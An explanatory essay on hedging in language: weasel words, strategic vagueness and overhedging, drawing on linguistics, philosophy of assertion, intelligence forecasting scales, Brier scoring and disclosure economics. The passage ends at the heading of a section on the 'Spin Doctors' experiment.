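# Hedging as evasion: weasel words, strategic vagueness and overhedging

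## What is a hedge, and when does it become evasive?

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, blurs it, or reduces the writer's commitment to it. "May", "about", "some", "I think" and "experts say" can all do this. People hedge often. *Hedged testimony*, a philosophy paper, cites a measured rate of one hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings. They usually have good reason. A doctor who thinks a rash is probably viral, but isn't sure, informs the patient better by saying "probably viral" than by saying "viral". But a writer can also use "probably" to give readers an impression without having to defend it, and the word alone doesn't show which purpose the writer had.

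In everyday English, to hedge against something is to protect oneself from it, and to hedge a question is to avoid answering it. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a German university's survey of the linguistic research, opens with these two senses from the 1987 Collins dictionary. At least one linguist, Skelton, deplored the technical term because it carries the everyday verb's bad reputation.

### Hedging the content and hedging the commitment

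The linguist George Lakoff introduced "hedge" as a technical term in *Hedges* (1973), for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He started from experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal bird. Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, with bats far down. Lakoff reasoned that if membership of a category comes in degrees, so does the truth of a sentence like "A penguin is a bird".

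To handle this, Lakoff borrowed fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. He guessed roughly that an American man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 and a man of 6'1" to degree 0.95. A hedge changes these degrees. "Very" lowers them, so the man of 6'1" is very tall only to degree 0.8. "Sort of" raises the degrees in the lower middle of the scale and reduces those at the top to zero. A chicken is sort of a bird, but a cow isn't a bird at all and a robin is fully one, so neither is sort of a bird.

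On this account, a hedged sentence can still be plainly false, as "A robin is sort of a bird" is. Lakoff's list of hedges also includes "very" and "strictly speaking", which sharpen a claim. Many later linguists use the term only for expressions that weaken one.

Lakoff's hedges mostly change the claim itself. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit and distinguished two kinds of hedge in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*. As Viadrina summarises it, an approximator changes the content ("His feet were sort of blue"), while a shield leaves the content as it was and changes the speaker's commitment to it ("I think his feet were blue"). If a ward has 41 patients, someone who says "about 40" is right, while someone who says "I think there are 40" is wrong but has warned the listener that the number may be off.

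Skelton objected that the division applies only to sentences in the abstract, not to how people use them. He has a point, since a person who says "about 40" without having counted is both approximating and admitting doubt. Writers also mix the two kinds freely. Oxford Lifelong Learning's *Textual Example* prints a passage from a law paper in which "somewhat less convincing" (an approximator) closely follows "it might be that" (a shield). The division is still worth keeping because a reader needs to check how wide the margin is for an approximator, and what the speaker had to go on for a shield.

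The philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a person who makes a bare statement signals knowledge, and that a hedge cancels the signal. His evidence comes from ordinary conversation. "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction, while "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" sounds fine. Similarly, "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but a strange one to "The monstera wilted, I think". Van Elswyk acknowledges that other philosophers dispute how much such examples prove. A hedge can appeal to a speaker with nothing to back a claim because it removes the listener's most obvious challenge. An honest hedger also gives up the signal of knowledge, but can still answer the follow-up, "Why do you think so?"

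People can also hedge with someone else's uncertainty. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weak answer to the question of which plant wilted, and van Elswyk points out that it implies nothing about the speaker's own view. If the speaker says "experts" instead of "Theresa", the listener has no particular person to ask. Whether a phrase is a hedge also depends on the question. "I think it wilted" directly answers "Do you think the monstera wilted?", but someone who measures hedging by counting "I think" would still include it.

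### What honest writers use hedges for

Scientists have a professional duty to hedge. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) draws on interviews with academics and a series of studies of research articles, and lists precision as the first function of hedges. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" because that is what is known, and "X causes Y" would misreport it, so dropping a hedge can be as inaccurate as adding one. In *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, Chen, Song and Heo (2017) cite work by Horn, who found that scientists often leave out the hedge when they paraphrase a hedged claim from the literature.

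Politeness is another honest use. Hyland argues that a flat assertion leaves the reader no role, whereas "we suggest" presents the claim as one position that colleagues may accept or refuse. Other hedges only mark an approximation, as in Lakoff's example, "Approximately half of the prime numbers are of the form 4N+1". A writer can use "approximately" here just to make the sentence true, without being in doubt or sparing anyone's feelings.

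Hyland also says that researchers hedge to protect themselves, which complicates any simple contrast between honest and evasive hedging. Their reputations depend on making the strongest claim the evidence supports, but overstatement is dangerous, so they distance themselves from the claim with phrases like "it seems that" or "the model implies". Hyland treats this as normal and adds that it is often impossible to find a single motive behind a given hedge. If he is right, the wish for self-protection can't be what makes a hedge evasive, because much ordinary scientific hedging would then count as evasive.

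A hedge is better judged by what the reader learns from it. The strength of a calibrated hedge matches how unsure the writer is, given the evidence. An evasive hedge lowers the writer's risk of being wrong without showing the reader how unsure the writer is or why. A researcher who writes "may" to stay out of trouble, but also says that the sample was small, has both protected herself and informed the reader. Overhedging is a different fault. It means hedging more often or more strongly than the writer's uncertainty warrants, whether to mislead readers or for some other reason, such as timidity.

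People also confuse hedging with other kinds of imprecision. A word is vague when its boundary is a region rather than a point, as Hersh and Caramazza describe in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*. For example, nobody can name the height at which "tall" begins. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate senses, like "bank". A phrase is general when its one clear sense covers many cases, as "a European capital" covers dozens of cities. Strategic vagueness means choosing a less precise statement than one could make because the imprecision serves the speaker. Despite its name, it often relies on generality. For example, a minister who knows the date of a decision but promises it "this year" is making a clear statement that is less specific than it could be.

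### Weasel words and the fallacy of hedging

People who distrust hedges call them "weasel words", a phrase that first appeared in print in 1900, in Stewart Chaplin's short story "Stained Glass Political Platform" in *The Century Magazine*. Chaplin wrote that weasel words empty the words beside them, as a weasel sucks out an egg and leaves the shell. Theodore Roosevelt, by then a former president, made the phrase famous in a speech in St. Louis on 31 May 1916, where he said that when a weasel word follows another word, nothing is left of the other. He credited the expression to Dave Sewall, a friend's older brother, who he said had used it in conversation in 1879.

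In its slightly different modern sense, a weasel word is a phrase that gives the impression of a specific or authoritative statement where there is none, such as "it is widely thought". Wikipedia's editors tag such phrases as a fault. Careful writers use them too. In a medical abstract, Chen and colleagues found the statement that "conflicting results have been reported" on a stomach infection in patients with HIV. They class it as a weasel because it doesn't name who reported the results or cite a source, and because the reader cannot tell which claim the results conflict about. Abstracts seldom include references, though, so the names may be missing because of the format.

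Jason (1988), in *Hedging as a Fallacy of Language*, argued that hedging can be an error of reasoning as well as of style, and that logic textbook writers had overlooked it because they looked only for ambiguity. In his first example, one speaker says that a man called Henry is totally selfish. The other objects that Henry once helped him find a job, so the first narrows the claim to say that Henry is totally selfish about things that affect his wallet. When the second speaker replies that Henry has often lent money to friends, the first says only that Henry "can be very selfish" about such things, which is true of anybody.

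The pattern is general. A person puts forward a thesis T. Someone produces evidence E that refutes it. The first person then substitutes T′, a weakened version of T that is consistent with E, and carries on. Jason lists four ways to get from T to T′:

- add an adverb that lowers the degree ("somewhat", "basically");
- add a qualifier that narrows the area ("about this matter", "today");
- replace a word by the denial of its opposite, so that "Kelly is bad" becomes "Kelly is not good", which leaves room for Kelly to be neither;
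- replace a strong modal word by a weaker one, so that the rabbit that "must" have gone down the hole only "may" have.

In a second form of the fallacy, the speaker qualifies the claim so heavily from the start that no evidence could count against it, and so never has to retreat. Jason gives the example of a speaker who maintains that a "true" Christian is less likely to commit crimes than a Muslim in the same circumstances. When the other speaker claims that Muslims in the United States have a lower crime rate than the general Christian population, the first replies that this population includes many people who are not true Christians. Jason also quotes a colour film manufacturer whose guarantee excludes any change in colour.

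Jason does not criticize jokes or polite understatement, such as "I am not quite convinced that you are entirely right." He also contrasts hedging with honest retraction, in which the speaker says that he may be wrong and goes to check.

Jason does better at describing the fallacy than at showing how common it is. His evidence is some product guarantees and two exchanges from a 1984 presidential debate, one of which fits his definition badly. Ronald Reagan had let slip that the CIA had a man in charge in Nicaragua, and when the questioner pressed him, he said he had misspoken. That is an explicit retraction, which Jason's own rule permits. A more serious problem is that a reasonable person ought to move from T to T′ on meeting E. Jason answers that the reasonable person withdraws T aloud and then, if he likes, argues for T′ separately. That seems right, but it means the fault is in not announcing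 the change, and T′ itself may be a good claim.

Sometimes T′ is worthless, and the terms "specificity" and "checkability" help to explain how. Specificity is how much a claim rules out about who, what, how much, when and under which conditions. "Henry can be selfish" rules out almost nothing. Checkability is whether a reader could use a known procedure to find out that a claim is false. Specific claims are often checkable, but not always. "The king had eleven bad dreams in May 1340" is highly specific, but there is no way to check it.

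### One sentence, four ways

Suppose a reporter has a town council's timings for buses on Mill Road, four weeks from before a new bus lane opened and four weeks from after. Journeys were ten per cent shorter in the second period, but that period ran into the school holidays, when traffic is lighter anyway. The reporter puts the chance that the lane itself made the buses faster at about three in four. She could write any of these:

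- Bare: "The new bus lane has made buses on Mill Road faster."
- Calibrated: "The new bus lane has probably made buses on Mill Road faster: council timings show journeys ten per cent shorter, though the later timings ran into the school holidays."
- Evasive: "Many believe the new bus lane may have improved travel on Mill Road."
- Overhedged: "Council timings appear to suggest that the new bus lane could possibly have made buses on Mill Road somewhat faster."

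Readers can test each hedge by asking whether it matches the writer's uncertainty, whether it comes with a reason or a source, and whether the sentence could still turn out to be false.

The bare sentence could turn out false, which is a merit. But readers will assume the reporter knows it is true, when she doesn't, and she has given them no source. If she had a full year of timings to support it, it might be the right sentence to print.

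"Probably" is a fair word for a three-in-four chance, and the calibrated version gives its source and the reason for doubt. Its claims can also be checked, and the ten per cent and the holiday dates are easy to look up. The "probably" is harder to test, since new timings that showed no gain would not prove that the word had been unreasonable. They would, however, show that the lane had not done what the reporter thought, and a reporter whose "probably" was wrong half the time would need to explain why.

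Every part of the evasive version is too vague to check. "May" could mean a chance of one in twenty or nineteen in twenty. "Many" doesn't identify who holds the belief. "Improved travel" could mean speed, safety or comfort. If the lane turns out to have slowed the buses, the reporter can reply that many people believed otherwise.

The last version is more forgivable. "Could possibly" suits a hunch and is much too weak for what the reporter has seen, and very little could show the sentence to be false. But it includes the council's timings, so a suspicious reader can check them and write a better sentence. Readers can tell from the page alone whether a sentence gives its source and whether anything could show it to be false. To judge whether the hedge matches the reporter's uncertainty, they would also have to know what she knew.

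The same problem arises for anyone who chooses text for a language model. A language model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus. To decide what to train on, its developers can give each document a document score, a number from a word count, a classifier or another language model. They can also upweight the documents they prefer, making them appear more often in training than in the source corpus. A developer who worries about models that state falsehoods with confidence might well upweight hedged text, on the theory that people who hedge are being honest about what they don't know and that the model will pick up the habit. The easiest score to compute for this purpose is hedge density, the number of hedges per sentence or per thousand words (Hyland found 14.6 per thousand in 56 research articles). Hedge density depends heavily on register, the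 variety of text used in a particular situation, such as news, forum discussion or instructions. It would also rank the overhedged sentence about Mill Road first, with five hedges, and the evasive one second, with two, ahead of the calibrated one, which has one.

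## How does a hedge keep a claim from being proved wrong?

To prove a claim wrong, people need to know what would count against it and who has to answer for it. A hedge can remove either. Suppose a landlord needs to tell the tenants of forty flats that his plumber left out a valve on Monday, so eleven flats will have no hot water until noon on Friday. If he said this and any of it were false, a tenant could find out by looking for the valve, asking the plumber, counting the flats without hot water, or running a tap on Friday afternoon. There are five common ways for the landlord to avoid these checks without lying.

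### Five ways out

He could remove the source, as in "It is said that a valve is missing." That is true as long as somebody has said so, so an inspector who finds every valve in place hasn't refuted it. Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, complained about this habit among his fellow intelligence analysts at the CIA. An analyst who writes that something "appears" to be the case, without adding "to us", has become "everybody or nobody at all". Kent thought "reportedly" was the worst case. His colleagues handled scores of reports a day, some almost certainly true and some almost certainly nonsense, and a reader can't tell from "reportedly" which kind a sentence is based on.

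The landlord could also blur the quantity. "Many flats are affected" is hard to dispute, because eleven out of forty is a lot to a tenant who expected none. "Some flats" is safer still, because it is strictly true of any number from one to forty. Even the word "certain" can blur a quantity. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, report nine studies with 2,784 participants. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. So a landlord who says he is "certain" that eleven flats are affected can still claim to be right if the number is fifteen.

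The word "may" weakens the claim to a bare possibility, as in "Flats may be without hot water." The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, mocks this use of "may" by confidently predicting that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. If they don't come, he isn't wrong, because "may" also implies "or may not", and if they do, he can say that he warned everyone. Kent nevertheless defended using "possible" on its own when an analyst knows only that an important event is neither certain nor impossible, and has no evidence for any odds. The word is then honest, and readers know to make plans in case the event happens.

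A landlord can write "A valve was left out" to avoid naming who left it out. Tenants can still check the valve, so the claim is easier to prove wrong than one hedged with "may", but they can't tell from it who was to blame. "Mistakes were made" is worse because it also omits which mistakes. Scientists routinely leave out who acted ("the samples were heated to 60 degrees"), but this misleads nobody because their names are at the top of the paper.

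Finally, he could leave the time or the conditions open: "Hot water will return once the necessary work is complete." If the taps are still cold in March, he can say the work isn't complete, and he can say the same on any later date, so the claim can never be proved false even though it may come true. Kent admitted that his own office did something similar. When officials insisted on an estimate that nobody could make, analysts sometimes wrote that a situation would probably continue "but only if", listed the conditions, and never said how likely they were. He described this as an attempt to stay honest, which it can be if the reader can watch for the conditions.

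Practised writers combine all five, as in "It is understood that some residents may have experienced disruption, which will be resolved in due course." The tenants learn almost nothing from this sentence, and on Friday they will have no specific claim to hold the landlord to.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

The landlord's letter works because people normally expect someone who makes a claim to stand behind it. Robert Brandom based a theory on this expectation in *Asserting*. On his account, a person who asserts something licenses her listeners to rely on the claim and repeat it, and she takes on the job of justifying it if anyone challenges her. Listeners who repeat the claim can pass a challenge back to her. A tenant who tells her daughter that the water will be off until Friday can answer "How do you know?" with "The landlord told me", and the landlord then has to give his reasons.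 With "It is said", the challenge can't be passed back in this way, because the phrase doesn't identify anyone who has to justify the claim.

Philosophers have raised two objections to Brandom's theory. Peter Pagin objects that a person can undertake to justify a claim without asserting it, as a student debater does when she agrees to defend whatever motion she draws. Others think that plain statements commit speakers to much less than Brandom supposes, since people often say "It'll rain later" when they are far from sure. A hedge can't remove a commitment that the plain statement never carried, so Benton and van Elswyk (2020) begin *Hedged Assertion* by asking what commitment a hedge weakens. They then ask how the hedge weakens it and whether the result is still an assertion.

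Blame can depend on whether a hedged claim still counts as an assertion. Suppose a doctor says "I think the rash is viral", and it turns out to be bacterial. If she was only reporting what she thought, she was right. If she was claiming that the rash is viral, with less than full backing, she was wrong but has an excuse. Most patients would expect her to say "I was wrong", which favours the second reading. An evasive speaker switches between the two readings, letting people take him to be talking about the rash while things go well and insisting that he was only describing his thoughts when they don't.

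A speaker who hedges still owes the listener something. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge changes what the hearer may reasonably believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility. The responsibility that remains can be considerable. Suppose a mechanic knows that a customer's brakes have failed and tells her that they "may need attention". He has said nothing false, but no customer would accept that as a defence, because his hedge implied that he didn't know. Even a mechanic who really was unsure would owe her a reason for mentioning the brakes, and a phone call if he found out more after she left.

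### Denying what everyone heard

A listener can only hold a speaker to what he implied if the speaker admits he meant it. The psychologists James Lee and Steven Pinker explain plausible deniability with the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer and remarks that perhaps they could settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the hint, while an honest one will find it hard to prove that the driver offered a bribe. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that such a denial doesn't have to be believable. Everyone present may know what the speaker was insinuating, but he can still insist on the innocent reading because he never stated the other one.

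A hedge lets a speaker suggest a claim without asserting it. If a club member says "Some people are asking where the money went", listeners will suspect the treasurer, but the speaker can protest that he was only reporting a question.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, measured how much listeners discount a hedge. They gave 112 students in Leeds short statements containing "probably" or "possibly" and asked how well each of ten probabilities, from 10 to 100 per cent, fitted what the speaker had in mind. When the statement was neutral, such as a forecast of slightly higher wages, the median best fit for "probably" was 66 per cent. When it was a criticism or an imposition, such as "You have probably made a big mistake", the median was 85 per cent. For "possibly", it rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Listeners assume that the speaker is being tactful,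 so they take the hedge to mean a higher probability.

A speaker can therefore make an accusation with a word that listeners take to mean 85 per cent likely, and later claim that he meant only 66 per cent. The exact gap is uncertain because all the unwelcome statements, but none of the neutral ones, were about "you" or "your", which Bonnefon and Villejoubert acknowledge as a possible bias. The same correction also hurts honest speakers. A doctor who is about two-thirds sure of a bad diagnosis and says "probably" may sound much surer than she is.

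### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts show this most clearly, because the event eventually happens or doesn't, and readers can ask whether the forecaster was right. In March 1951, US intelligence judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the wording, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had argued over the text before agreeing on it, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

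President Kennedy had a more serious version of this problem in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

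Intelligence officers aren't the only people who disagree about what these phrases mean. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, asked 1,700 people to put percentages on common phrases, and most of the answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20 and 80 per cent. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, readings of "realistic possibility" varied more than those of any other phrase. In official British use, it means 40 to 50 per cent. People who take online quizzes don't represent the public, but it is hard to see how that alone would explain such wide disagreement.

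A forecast that says only "a real possibility" can't be scored, because it doesn't state a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 20 per cent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while one who said 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If both had written "a real possibility" instead, no one could tell which of them had made the better forecast.

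One event doesn't settle much, of course, since things with a 20 per cent chance do happen. The score becomes fair over many forecasts. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *q*, a forecaster who always says *p* will average

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, which is due to chance. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to state the true odds. If twenty out of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who says 20 per cent each time averages a score of 0.16, and one who says 80 per cent averages 0.52. A forecaster who writes "a real possibility" each time can't be scored, because there is no *p* to put into the formula. This is how, as Tetlock told the Harvard Business Review, "vague verbiage gives you political safety".

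A hedge can also hide good work. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) covers 3,622 forecasts taken from intelligence reports. The researchers could translate 2,013 of them into probabilities and score them, but they couldn't code the other 1,609, or 44 per cent. The scored forecasts were very well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident, meaning that the analysts claimed less certainty than their results justified. Analysts this good would seem to benefit from a track record, but nearly half of their forecasts couldn't contribute to one.

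### Giving the words fixed meanings

Kent's remedy was to keep the words but give them fixed meanings. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then saw that neither their evidence nor their readers could support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. Kent kept "possible" off the scale, for cases where the analyst couldn't give odds, and forbade anyone to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "just possible". He also noticed that stacking hedges lowers the odds. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 per cent, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 75 per cent of 75 per cent, or about 56 per cent, which is hardly what the writer intends.

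Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted. They thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and that a phrase like "may well" had a flavour worth keeping. Kent replied that they were using such phrases to suggest odds without having to state any. But he conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent lost the argument at the time, but US intelligence later issued scales of its own, as did the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

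| Kent's chart | US intelligence, 2015 | IPCC, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain: 87–99% | almost certain: 95–99% | virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | very likely: 80–95% | very likely: 90–100% |
| probable: 63–87% | likely: 55–80% | likely: 66–100% |
| chances about even: 40–60% | roughly even chance: 45–55% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
| probably not: 20–40% | unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 0–33% |
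| | very unlikely: 5–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
| almost certainly not: 2–12% | almost no chance: 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

When a published scale defines "likely", anyone can score a run of forecasts that use the word, and the writer can't decide afterwards what it meant. But the reader has to know which scale applies. The IPCC, whose bands overlap, can call a 90 per cent chance "likely", while an American intelligence analyst would call it "very likely". The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A bare "probably" doesn't separate likelihood from confidence, which can differ when, for example, a person is very confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

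Writers can also publish a scale and then ignore it. Friedman and colleagues point to the US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It listed fourteen terms with their probability bands, but its key judgments used none of them. They used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead, so a reader had to guess whether the agencies meant that the claims were very probable or that the evidence was good. Kesselman (2008) studied the wording of 58 years of US intelligence estimates and found no consistent usage. The most common word by far was "will", which isn't a hedge and appeared more than 700 times.

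### What rounding loses, and the worry about false precision

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when writers use words instead of numbers, assuming they follow an agreed scale. They used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 forecasters gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the band it would fall into under a given vocabulary, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. A vocabulary with two bands represents phrases such as "we judge", from which a reader learns only that the writer thinks the claim more likely than not.

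| Average worsening of Brier scores | Official scale, seven bands | Confidence levels, three bands | "We judge", two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' figures look alarming partly because their scores were so low. Someone who gives a 3 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0009. If that forecast is moved to the middle of the lowest of three bands, it becomes 16.7 per cent and the score becomes 0.028, which is thirty times worse but still good. Comparing across the columns is more useful. For most forecasters, the official seven-band scale worsens scores by less than one per cent, so words with fixed meanings do little harm. Very coarse vocabularies do the damage, and most of it is to the best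 forecasters' scores.

Even this understates the loss from ordinary hedging, because the researchers assumed that every reader would take each word to mean the middle of its band. Kent's colleagues disagreed among themselves about what such words meant.

Many analysts reply that numbers mislead more than words do. Mark Lowenthal, in a standard textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than "greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words in 2007 by saying that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar argument in 1937, when he wrote that there was no scientific basis for any probability on some matters, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

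Lowenthal's two numbers, six and seven in ten, both fall in the band from 57 to 71 per cent when the scale has seven equal parts. Rounding the tournament forecasts in that band to its middle made the scores 2.3 per cent worse overall and 7 per cent worse for superforecasters, so the difference between his numbers did contain some information, though not much. About three-quarters of the forecasters' numbers were multiples of five, so they weren't claiming great exactness. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

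Keynes's objection is harder to answer. The tournament forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers had worded each question so that a judge could settle it. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the price of copper twenty years ahead. Some evidence also suggests that using numbers can do harm. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that decision makers who received numbers were more cautious about risky action. But people asked to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were poor at the task. A forecaster with no basis for odds should say so, and Kent reserved "possible" for that purpose. This doesn't justify writing "a fair chance" when forecasters have privately agreed on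 30 per cent.

### How fear of blame changes a forecast

Besides hiding the probability he has in mind, a forecaster may report a different one. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to imagine giving a friend bad news. In one story the friend had just bought a used car, and in the other he had put his savings into shares. The participants were told to suppose a 50 per cent chance that the car would break down or the shares would lose value. They picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle. They then said whether they had wanted to communicate the probability they had in mind, to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong.

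Tact and caution together made up 41.6 per cent of the answers. Of the 136 answers from people who said they only wanted to inform, 76 used "evenly probable", the right phrase. Of the 41 from people guarding against being wrong, only 8 used it, while 18 chose a phrase for a lower probability and 15 chose one for a higher probability. That makes sense, because a friend may blame them for a false alarm or for a warning that never came.

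When Sirota and Juanchich converted the phrases into percentages, using each person's own reading of them, the cautious speakers averaged 11.6 points below the informative ones. That comparison is a little misleading. The informative speakers averaged about 57 per cent and the cautious ones about 46, which is nearer to 50, but the cautious average was that close because some of their estimates were too low and others too high. Forty-one answers is also a small sample, and someone who picked a low phrase carelessly might call it caution afterwards. Still, this kind of evasion is easy to overlook, because "a small probability" sounds like an ordinary estimate and the friend cannot know that the speaker privately thought the chance was even.

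In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested whether forecasters get more credit when they use numbers instead of words. They ran two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants. Each participant read a financial adviser's forecast that a substantial rise in a company's shares was "unlikely" or "likely", or that it had a low or high percentage chance (about 20 or 70 per cent in the first experiment, 25 or 75 in the second). The participants imagined following the forecast, learned what the shares did, and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame he deserved, and how much they would trust him again.

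Neither format won overall. For high probabilities it made no difference. For low ones it depended on the outcome:

- If the shares rose after all, the adviser who had given a percentage kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely".
- If the shares didn't rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more.

Collins and Mandel explain this by the advice people hear in a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy". "A 25 per cent chance of rising" draws attention to the rise, and participants in the second experiment rated it as a less clear recommendation. A forecaster who seems to give clear advice gets more praise when it works out and more blame when it doesn't. Once Collins and Mandel had allowed for how clear the advice seemed, the numerical accuracy of the forecast had almost no further connection with the adviser's credibility.

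Although the advisers were invented and the money was imaginary, the result suggests that forecasters can use numbers as well as vague words to avoid being judged wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a low probability, he can say that he did give it one chance in four. He loses that defense only when somebody keeps score of his forecasts. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts use numbers for the forecast and give their advice separately and openly, with reasons.

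## Why would a speaker be vague rather than lie or say nothing?

A vague statement is hard to prove wrong, but silence is impossible to prove wrong and takes less effort, and a lie can gain the speaker more if people believe it. A speaker who chooses vagueness must therefore expect silence and lying to have drawbacks. The drawbacks of silence depend on what readers assume when a speaker says nothing, while those of lying depend on the speaker's conscience and reputation, and on whether anyone would believe the lie.

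### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose a dealer is selling a used piano whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. He knows the quality, and buyers will pay £100 for each point they expect. He has an inspector's certificate, which he can show or hide but can't forge.

If buyers learned nothing from a dealer's silence, they would expect the average quality, 3, and pay £300. A dealer with a 4 or a 5 can get more by showing his certificate. Buyers who work this out will take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and pay £200, so a dealer with a 3 shows his certificate too. Silence then means a 1 or a 2 and earns £150, so a dealer with a 2 shows his. Only a dealer with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his certificate, and buyers pay him £100 because they can infer the quality from his silence.

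Economists call this unravelling. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces the approach to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 analysed speakers who can withhold information but can't lie. Unravelling happens only if buyers assume the worst and know that the dealer has a certificate. If some dealers never had their pianos inspected, a dealer who says nothing may simply have no certificate to show.

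Many people also judge silence too charitably when they have no such reason to. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

### True ranges that mislead

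Suppose the dealer can also state any range that includes the true quality. If he has a 2, he can truthfully say "at least 2". A trusting buyer assumes the quality is the average of those that fit the statement. A sceptical buyer asks why he didn't say "at least 3", and concludes that it would have been false.

| True quality | What the dealer says | Trusting buyer expects | Sceptical buyer expects |
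|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | "at least 2" | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | "at least 3" | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | "at least 4" | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 |

By being vague, the dealer with a 2 gets £350 from a trusting buyer, compared with £300 for silence and £200 for the exact truth. A sceptic pays him £200, the same as for the exact truth and more than for silence. So vagueness earns him at least as much as silence or the exact truth from either buyer.

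Real speakers use such ranges too. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann point out in *Spin Doctors* (2021) that a college ranked 10th is likely to call itself a "top 10" college. Researchers often write "significant at the 5 percent level" when a result only just qualifies, and give the exact figure when it is impressive. Companies can describe their results the same way.

A rule that allowed only exact figures or silence would reduce the harm to trusting buyers but might leave sceptics worse off. If most buyers were trusting, dealers with a 1 or a 2 would keep quiet. Trusting buyers would then overpay for a 2 by £100 instead of £150, but sceptics could no longer tell a 1 from a 2. Deversi and colleagues mention a similar case, in which makers of salad dressings did not volunteer the fat content when it was high.

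Deversi and colleagues compared the gain with the loss in a version with qualities from 0 to 5. They proved that requiring exact figures leaves readers better informed on average, whatever the share of trusting readers. If half are trusting, the average squared error is 0.75 when speakers must be exact and 1.15 when they may use ranges. Sceptics don't lose enough to reverse the result, because fewer speakers can profit from silence when sceptics are numerous.

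### The Spin Doctors experiment

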